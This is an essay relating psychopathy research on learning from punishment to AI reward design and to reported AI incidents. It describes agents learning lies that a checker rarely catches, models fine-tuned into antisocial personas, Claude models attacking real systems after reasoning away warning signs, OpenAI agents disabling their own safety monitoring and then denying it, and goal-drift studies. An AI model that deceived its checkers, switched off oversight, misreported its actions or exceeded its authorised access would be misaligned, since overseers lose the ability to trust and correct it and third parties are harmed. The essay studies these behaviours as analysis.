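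*A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (Dickison, Neo and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable sign that people with more psychopathic traits are unusually sensitive or insensitive to punishment. The researchers studied 231 adults from Dunedin, New Zealand, having advertised for people with features such as criminal convictions or a talent for conning others. They recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps during tasks, measuring brain responses associated with reward, with punishment and with the conflict between a wish to act and a reason not to. None of these responses was significantly correlated with any of four groups of psychopathic traits, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

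The expected correlations did appear when the same people answered questionnaires about their sensitivity to reward and punishment. People who describe themselves as bold also describe themselves as unworried, but their brains may not differ much in the way the questionnaires suggest. In a further exploratory analysis, the most disinhibited people seemed more sensitive to conflict and punishment than others, the opposite of what the LessWrong essay would predict.

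### Estimating how fast people learn

Some researchers have fitted versions of the learning rule to people's choices, because it can distinguish between explanations that would produce similar error counts. They look for the settings, such as the learning rate, that best reproduce each person's choices.

In *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013) had 36 women choose between a blue and a green rectangle 290 times. The women could use the recent record of winning colours, the number of points on offer and advice from a partner whose reliability kept changing. The researchers used a model in which every woman learned the odds in the same, near-ideal way, and estimated how much those odds influenced each woman's choices. A woman with a low estimate would treat a 70 percent chance of winning as if it were 55 percent, while a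 woman with a much higher estimate would treat it as 88 percent.

Women who reported less anxiety or less fear made less use of the record of wins, with correlations of −0.36 and −0.34. Women who were less anxious or more confident that they could charm and manipulate people made less use of the advice. These results suggest that a person might learn the odds correctly but not act on them, a possibility the table leaves out. But because Brazil and colleagues did not estimate a separate learning rate for each woman, they couldn't rule out differences in learning. The task also had no real punishments, since a wrong choice merely won nothing.

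Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, estimated learning rates and included losses in their task. They showed 43 Japanese students four abstract pictures, 60 times each. The right response usually won 10 yen for two of the pictures and usually prevented a 10-yen loss for the other two. In each pair, the right response was to press a key for one picture and do nothing for the other.

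Students with strong callous and manipulative traits made no more errors than students with weak ones, and they learned at about the same rate from actual losses. They differed only in learning more slowly when they avoided a loss, so they were slower to learn what was safe. Their average learning rate in those cases was 0.33, compared with 0.49 for the others. Someone who expected to lose 10 yen and lost nothing would then expect to lose 6.7 yen next time at the lower rate and 5.1 yen at the higher one.

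Oba and colleagues offer a reason why a lower learning rate did not hurt the callous students' performance. In their task, the wrong response went unpunished a fifth of the time, and a person with a high learning rate would overreact to those exceptions. A lower learning rate can help or hurt, depending on how noisy the outcomes are and how often the rules change, so nobody can call a person's learning rate a defect without knowing what the person is trying to learn.

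A second experiment with 55 students did not cleanly replicate the result. Callous traits were almost unrelated to the learning rate for avoided losses, with a correlation of −0.06. The expected link appeared only among students low in impulsive traits. But among anxious students, the more callous ones learned faster from losses. Oba and colleagues tested many combinations of traits and learning rates, so chance could produce a few associations like these.

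Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, tested 86 Dutch adults on a game like Brazil's. In each of 160 rounds, players watched an adviser recommend a card, chose a colour and bet between one and ten points. Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to how often players were right overall, how often they followed the advice or how much they bet. Players with stronger traits were less accurate only while the adviser's reliability was changing, with a correlation of −0.24. In the model, players with stronger antisocial traits appeared to adjust less to such changes. Driessen and colleagues call these results exploratory because they did not correct for multiple comparisons and a second statistical method did not confirm the link between antisocial traits and accuracy when conditions were changing.

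None of these studies tested prisoners, and none found that people with psychopathic traits were worse at the task overall. They give little support to the idea that a low learning rate for punishment explains much of psychopathy. A study of prisoners could still find a low learning rate. Preferably, it would use a task like Newman and Kosson's, in which participants face losses both with and without a chance to win.

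### What a penalty is to a machine

"Punishment" means much less in AI. A standard reinforcement learner receives one number after each action, and a penalty is just a low number. If the learner earns 1 for an ordinary step and −10 for breaking a vase, adding 10 to every reward changes these to 11 and 0. Neither number is negative now, but the learner should still avoid breaking the vase because 0 is worse than 11.

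This is exactly true for a task that never ends, if the learner discounts future rewards at a constant rate. Let γ, a number below 1, be the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so that a reward two steps away counts γ² as much as one now. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every possible way of behaving by

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

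Adding c = 10 to every reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, raises the value of every option by 100, so the best option stays the best. People respond differently. A worker who loses £10 from a £110 bonus ends up with the same money as one who gets a £100 bonus, but many people would feel that only the first had been punished.

The constant does matter if the learner can end the task. A robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches a door will learn to get there quickly. If its designers add 2 points to each step, it gains a point per step and scores higher by never leaving. The constant can also affect how the machine explores. Suppose a machine starts with an estimate of 0 for two actions that are really worth 1 and 3, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. If it tries the worse action first, its estimate for that action rises above 0, and it may never try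 the other. Subtracting 4 from both values makes them −3 and −1. The machine's estimate for whichever action it tries first then falls below 0, so it tries the other too and finds the better one. Designers usually add some random exploration to keep the machine from settling on the worse action.

Language model training can make the zero point matter even less. In one common method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average. Scores of 0, 0, 10 and 10 count as −5, −5, 5 and 5, and subtracting 20 from all four original scores would not change these values. If all four attempts scored −20, the model would learn nothing from the scores, however bad its answers were, because no attempt would be below average. This is a real failure to learn from punishment, but it applies equally to reward,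 since four perfect scores would also teach the model nothing.

A machine can have the selective weakness that the LessWrong essay describes, but somebody would normally have to build it in. Suppose a learner uses a learning rate (α) of 0.3 when an outcome is better than it expected and 0.05 when it is worse. It repeatedly takes a gamble that has an equal chance of paying 10 or −10, so the true average is 0. Its estimate will settle around 7.1, where a win raises it by about 0.9 and a loss lowers it by the same amount. More experience will not correct this, so the machine would keep overrating risky actions. An engineer could predict this from the two learning rates without any knowledge of psychopathic prisoners.

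### Learning not to get caught

Designers can penalize only the behavior they detect, so the more typical problem with penalties in AI training is that the system learns from them very well but learns something its designers did not mean to teach.

Suppose an AI agent writes reports on its own work. An honest report scores 0. A lie scores 5 if the checker accepts it and −10 if the checker catches it. The checker catches careless lies half the time, so they score an average of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, and the agent learns not to tell them. But if the checker catches careful lies only one time in ten, they score an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so an agent that discovers careful lying will prefer it to honesty.

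Raising the penalty to 50 makes careful lies worth −0.5, so honesty becomes the best choice again. If the agent then finds a kind of lie that the checker catches only once in a hundred times, telling it is worth 4.45, and the designers would have to raise the penalty above 495 to deter it. They would do better to improve the checker, because each increase in the penalty leaves the agent with the same reason to look for lies that are harder to catch.

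Blair's psychopathic volunteers did nearly the opposite. They kept making a choice that reliably lost them points, whereas the agent stops doing whatever loses it points and finds a substitute that doesn't. Many people with an ordinary conscience act like the agent when a penalty is their only reason to behave. Some drivers, for example, brake for a speed camera and accelerate afterwards. A successful fraudster may resemble the agent more closely, but that is because he learns from punishment unusually well.

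Byrnes doubts that punishment is why most people behave decently. Parents deliberately reward and punish their children all the time, but twin and adoption studies suggest that the home a child grows up in has little effect on adult behaviour. He predicts that a psychopathic person raised entirely with rewards would still be psychopathic. If he is right, the LessWrong essay is wrong about why people follow rules, and an AI agent that learned perfectly from penalties could still lack whatever makes people considerate when nobody is watching.

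### After training stops

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often freeze the weights when they release a model. In the learning rule, α is then zero, so V stays at 5 no matter how many penalties the model receives.

The model can still respond to criticism during a conversation, because the criticism becomes part of its input. If a user complains that the model deleted a file, it may be more careful for the rest of the session. A new conversation starts from the same weights and includes the complaint only if the system has saved a note of it. The developer may also use such complaints to train a later version.

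The frozen model retains neither praise nor blame, whereas Blair's volunteers learned from their gains. It is more like someone who can't form new memories, though it can look like a person who apologizes convincingly and then does the same thing the next day. The remedy is also different, since a developer can retrain the model or give it a way to keep notes, and neither has an obvious counterpart in the treatment of offenders.

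### Would separate systems for reward and punishment help?

The LessWrong essay predicts that learning from rewards and learning from penalties will be separate processes in future AI agents, as they are in Gray's model of the brain, and recommends that engineers make sure both work. Its reasoning is that finding food and escaping predators are different problems, and an animal may have to work on both at once.

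Splitting the two changes nothing by itself. Suppose an agent keeps one estimate of an action's rewards, V₊, and another of its penalties, V₋, which is zero or negative. It updates each with the usual rule:

$$V_+ \leftarrow V_+ + \alpha (r_+ - V_+), \qquad V_- \leftarrow V_- + \alpha (r_- - V_-)$$

If the agent adds the two estimates before it chooses, the sum follows the original rule exactly, with r equal to r₊ + r₋, so the agent behaves just like one that never separated them. The separation matters only if the two learning rates differ or the agent combines the estimates in some other way.

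Using separate learning rates for rewards and penalties is risky because it allows an agent to be selectively slow to learn from penalties, as the overrated gamble showed. An agent with one rate for everything can be slow to learn, but not from penalties alone. The essay's proposal would therefore create the conditions for the weakness it is meant to prevent. However, the essay predicts that the split will happen anyway, in which case checking both halves is sensible.

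Limiting an agent's expected penalty, instead of adding it to the reward, could be useful. Suppose an action brings a reward of 12 and a penalty of −10. An agent that adds them gets 2 and goes ahead. Its designers could instead tell it to choose the action with the highest reward among those whose expected penalty is no worse than −3. It would then refuse the action even if the reward rose to 1,000. AI researchers already study methods that maximize a reward while keeping some penalty within a limit. The benefit comes from the limit, which designers can justify without referring to psychopathy.

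The limit still works only as well as the penalty is measured. If the agent counts a penalty only when somebody catches it lying, a kind of lie that is caught once in a hundred times has an expected penalty of −0.1, which is well within the limit, so the agent could tell any number of them.

The human research is more useful for designing tests than for designing agents. The psychopathic prisoners in Newman and Kosson's study had trouble avoiding punishment only when they could also earn rewards, so an agent that behaves safely when harm earns no reward may not when harm is rewarded. Testers could gradually increase the reward for a harmful action while keeping the penalty fixed. An agent that takes the action once the reward exceeds the penalty is doing what its designers trained it to do, and they need to change the reward or penalty or set a limit. If it keeps taking the action during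 training even though the penalty is clearly larger and arrives every time, it has a learning problem like the one Blair reported.

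## What harmful behaviour in current AI systems looks like

An AI agent that does harm may be maximizing something, acting out a character, or continuing a task without checking what it is doing. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only copy of somebody's thesis. A fixed-objective optimizer would do this because every deleted file raised its score. An agent with an antisocial persona might do it because a spiteful character would. A carelessly persistent agent might assume a backup existed without checking. All three delete the thesis, but they should behave differently in other situations.

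| | Fixed-objective optimizer | Antisocial persona | Careless persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that doesn't help with the task | None on purpose | Likely | Only by accident |
| Response to clear proof of harm | None, unless the harm affects its score | Little | Stops |
| Nastiness in unrelated conversations | Only if it is useful there | Likely | Unlikely |

### Training a model to answer like a psychopath

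Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave language models antisocial personas in order to study them, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. The three Dark Triad personality traits are psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a sensitive ego) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation and flexible morals).

The team first gave 318 adults a 27-item questionnaire on the three traits, along with tests of empathy, risk-taking, moral judgment and honesty. They then looked for the measures that best predicted each trait, using the 277 people with complete data. People who scored higher on psychopathy tended to feel less sympathy for others and more pleasure at others' suffering, and were slightly more likely to be male. Neither people's answers to moral dilemmas nor how often they lied for their own gain helped predict psychopathy. The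 empathy measures were also self-reports, so the main result is largely a correlation between answers to different questionnaires.

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which means they trained the finished models a little further on new examples. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement from a personality questionnaire and supplied an extreme answer, such as "strongly agree". The psychopathy set had 64 statements, or 44 for OpenAI's models, because the other 20 broke the company's usage policies. The Machiavellianism set had 36. No example told a model to lie or hurt anyone.

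The researchers tested the results on the dilemmas, the honesty task and the 27-item questionnaire, which shared no items with the training sets. In half of the dilemmas, the harm would do too little good to justify it, so both utilitarians and people who follow strict moral rules would refuse. Breaking a man's arm to stop him spraying graffiti would be an example. In the other half, the harm would prevent something worse, and the two groups would disagree.

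| Measure | Unmodified models | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Chose harm that both groups reject | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Chose harm that the groups disagree about | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Truths that helped someone else, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.02 | 2.23 |

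Training on a few dozen questionnaire answers changed how the models responded to quite different questions. Training on the opposite answers lowered the average Dark Triad score from 2.73 to 1.89.

Lulla and colleagues say these shifts closely mirrored human antisocial profiles, but the match for psychopathy is poor. Harmful choices and lies did not help predict psychopathy in people, yet the models trained on psychopathy made more harmful choices and told more lies. Those models also scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, and were less psychopathic than the models trained on Machiavellianism. The training seems to have produced a generally nasty character rather than a specifically psychopathic one.

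The human and AI results seem to match better for narcissism, but the human evidence is weak. Lying predicted narcissism in people, and the AI models trained on narcissism lied most, an average of 1.62 times out of 3. However, the statistical model behind the human result predicted people's narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average score for everyone would have.

Some of the change may be damage to the models from training. A model that answered at random would choose harm half the time and tell 1.5 self-serving lies out of 3 on average, which is almost exactly what the psychopathy-trained models did on two of these measures. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that training on such short answers made the models worse at following instructions. But random answers can't explain everything, because the rate at which the models chose harm in the more difficult dilemmas rose from about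 half to 71 percent. A tendency to agree could explain that rise, but half of the training answers were "strongly disagree", which should have discouraged it.

### Characters learned from text

Thirty-six answers are too few to teach a model a personality from scratch. More likely, the model had already learned from human writing how many sorts of people talk, and the answers indicated which sort to imitate. Suppose the odds against a callous character are a million to one before fine-tuning, and each answer is twice as likely to come from a callous character as from an ordinary one. Twenty answers multiply the odds of a callous character by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which makes the two characters about equally likely. After 36 answers, the odds favour the callous character by nearly 69,000 to one. Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights and doesn't calculate odds, but the example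 shows how so few answers could have a large effect.

The same idea could explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They found that training a language model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Lulla and colleagues cite similar work in which models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions produced hate speech and harmful stereotypes. Hate speech would not help an optimizer get trivia questions wrong, but a character who misleads people on purpose might well be hateful too.

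Other researchers have looked for such characters inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and these shift in a consistent direction when it writes in, say, a deceitful manner. Chen and colleagues called such a direction a persona vector in 2025. If h is the model's current activations and v is the vector, researchers can replace h with

$$h' = h + cv$$

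where a positive c makes the trait stronger and a negative c makes it weaker. This is useful for monitoring, since developers could watch for a rise in the activations along v before the model does anything wrong. It doesn't show that the model has whatever makes a human being deceitful.

Training data about AI can also affect how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

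The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31 percent. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, raised it to 51 percent, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 percent. The researchers had generated these documents to match the test questions. On questions the documents did not match, those about badly behaved AI made no difference, but those about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

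Calling machines psychopaths might therefore help make them behave that way, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Once all four models had received further training as assistants, the one that had read extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

### The circularity problem

Tice and colleagues also gave their models a multiple-choice personality test that covers psychopathy. High scores on such a test are hard to interpret because a model's training data probably includes crime novels, psychology textbooks and some of the questionnaires. The test may therefore measure how well the model has learned psychologists' descriptions of psychopaths.

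If an agent with access to a bank account imitates a fictional swindler, its victims still lose their money, so the claim about behaviour is largely unaffected. But imitation seriously weakens the claim about mechanism, because a psychopathic person doesn't become callous by reading about callous people, and so the AI and the person give the same answers for different reasons.

The problem also affects prediction, since a persona will probably reproduce what people have written about psychopaths whether or not it is true. The models trained on psychopathy reported little sympathy for others, which matches the popular picture of a psychopath. But Larsen and his colleagues found that most tests of people with high PCL-R scores had detected no lack of empathy. A better test would use a finding too obscure or surprising for a model to copy. In the startle experiments, for example, psychopathic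 prisoners showed less fear in only one of four conditions. If a model with a psychopathic persona showed a similar pattern in a new task that nobody had written about, a shared cause would be more plausible.

Questionnaires designed for people are also of doubtful validity for models. Psychopathy questionnaires often ask about reckless behaviour or trouble with the law, and a language model has no such history to report. Even its answers about attitudes may not predict what it does. Psychologists face the same difficulty with manipulative people, which is why a PCL-R rater also reads the case files. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a log of its actions over many tasks.

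Lulla and colleagues' tests were limited, since each dilemma was a single question with no consequences. The researchers left out the gambling tasks they had given to people, because those depend on feedback over many rounds. Those tasks would have been the closest to the experiments on learning from punishment.

### Carrying on regardless

In the most serious recent incidents, AI agents showed little sign of a nasty character. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

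Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when this could do harm. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It was judging its own products, but has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

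The models went wrong in different ways. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran it from points partway through the incident and made that evidence clearer, it acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

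The earlier model of noticing and minding can be adapted to these cases. Suppose an action gains an agent 5 and would cost somebody else 20 if the surroundings are real. If the agent thinks the probability of this is p and gives other people's losses a weight of w, the action is worth

$$5 - 20wp$$

to it. With w = 0.3, the action is worth 0.8 when p is 70 percent and −1 when p is 100 percent, so the agent carries on until p passes about 83 percent. With w = 0.5, it should stop once p passes 50 percent, but it may carry on if biased reasoning keeps its estimate at 30 percent. Mythos 5's behaviour fits either a low weight or a biased estimate.

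An agent with w = 0 would ignore harm even when it was certain to occur, unless the harm affected its score. Mythos 5 and the internal model did both stop eventually, but this doesn't prove that they were concerned for the victims. A model might stop only because it has learned not to attack real systems without permission. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how much harm the attack would do while keeping the permission the same.

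The closest parallel with the psychology of psychopathy is response modulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but the evidence influenced it less in the middle of a task. Similarly, psychopathic prisoners reacted normally to a threat when they were watching for it, but weakly when they were already concentrating on something else.

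But the prisoners' lapse concerned events a fraction of a second apart, and according to the attention theory, the threat barely registered. Each of the Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 wrote about the warning signs before explaining them away. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the surroundings were real or simulated. This is more like an engineer with a deadline who reads a safety warning and finds a reason why it doesn't apply. Many people without psychopathic traits do this. The models' instructions were also wrong, which may have made them slower to believe the warning signs.

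Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but found that it had become less common in newer models and had not increased during reinforcement learning. That counts a little against Byrnes's prediction that reinforcement learning will make models that began as imitators more ruthless. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

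According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that work for long periods can solve difficult problems, but their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI suspended internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* adds that this happened in two coding tasks and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

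"Benign" can only describe the agents' motives here, because disabled monitoring is equally useless whatever the motive. The denial is harder to explain as persistence and looks more like the lying that the PCL-R counts towards psychopathy. But a language model can also give a false account of its own actions because that account is a likely continuation of the text. There would be much stronger evidence of lying if an agent mentioned the change in its private reasoning just before denying that it had made it.

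### Maximizing one thing when told to balance two

None of these incidents required a fixed objective. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested for one more directly by checking whether two small, older language models slip into maximizing a single quantity over a long series of simple decisions.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested two language models in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random disturbances, as a thermostat does, and both models largely succeeded. When they had to manage two such quantities, both models often began well but then pushed one far beyond its target. One model increased the amount it consumed at every step. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other quantity.

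Another task closely resembled the ten-unit machine's choice. Each model had to divide a limited amount between two goals, with diminishing returns on each. Both models often put everything into one goal. They did much better when the instructions included a hint about balance, though they still sometimes failed after a good start.

After every step, the models received a score that rewarded balance, yet they chose the extreme, which lowered their score. Pihlakas and colleagues compare this to a runaway optimizer, and it does look like one from the outside, but a fixed-objective optimizer would have scored higher. Unlike the ten-unit machine, which chose the extreme because its designers had given it the wrong objective, these models had the right one.

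A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the original instructions. This would explain why they started well and rarely recovered, but not why the problem appeared with two goals and not with one. Researchers could test it by replacing a model's record of its lopsided choices with a balanced record. If the model then started balancing its goals again, copying would be the likely cause.

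In that case, these models would resemble the card players in Newman's experiment, who kept playing after the odds had turned against them. Pihlakas and colleagues also describe a study in which language models played slot machines. The models chased their losses, as human gamblers do, and went bankrupt more often when they could choose their own targets and bets. But compulsive gamblers and impulsive people also persist like this, so the behaviour isn't specific to psychopathy, and it is especially unlike that of the cold planner in Nerantzi's argument.

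### Holding on to a goal

A system with a fixed objective should also be hard to persuade to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. For example, a model instructed to maximize profits received emails and news articles urging it to reduce carbon emissions. All four models drifted from their assigned goals to some extent. They drifted much less when the instructions stated the goal forcefully, and the best model kept to its goal almost perfectly through a very long simulation.

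Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment and found almost no drift in any of the recent models they tested. But when these models took over from an older model that had already drifted and read the record of its decisions, several tended to continue in the same direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the investment tests.

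Keeping to an assigned goal can itself be harmful. Menon and colleagues also had models run the queue in a simulated emergency department and told them to put insured patients first. Administrators in the simulation sent messages urging the models to treat the sickest patients first. Critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step, so one who waited three steps had about a 49 percent chance of dying. Most of the recent models generally kept to the insurance rule.

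This is the closest these experiments come to the machine the comparison describes, because the models had information about the deaths and mostly put the goal first. But the goal lasted only as long as the instructions, and different instructions would probably have produced a different queue. A clerk who applies a cruel rule because a manager insists does wrong, but few people would diagnose psychopathy from that alone. The models may also have given the deaths little weight because the patients were obviously fictional.

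In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 steps and then silently edited the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal. This extra reasoning is only loosely comparable to the five-second pause that helped psychopathic card players, because the models were not told about the change and it was not unreasonable for them to rely on the earlier conversation.

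The strongest evidence against a single fixed objective comes from coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Each agent then worked through 12 programming tasks, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break rules that conflicted with security or privacy than rules that protected them. In the test that set speed against security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task.

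An optimizer could behave like this if its objective function contained several values, including privacy, and the comments persuaded it that the rule was dangerous, but not if obeying the rule were all that counted. These two agents also drifted in the opposite direction from what the comparison with psychopaths suggests, because they disobeyed to protect people. The third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, did drift away from privacy.

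People can also exploit an agent's protective values. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could invent a security problem and use it to make an agent ignore legitimate instructions. A swindler exploits a conscientious employee's concern in much the same way.
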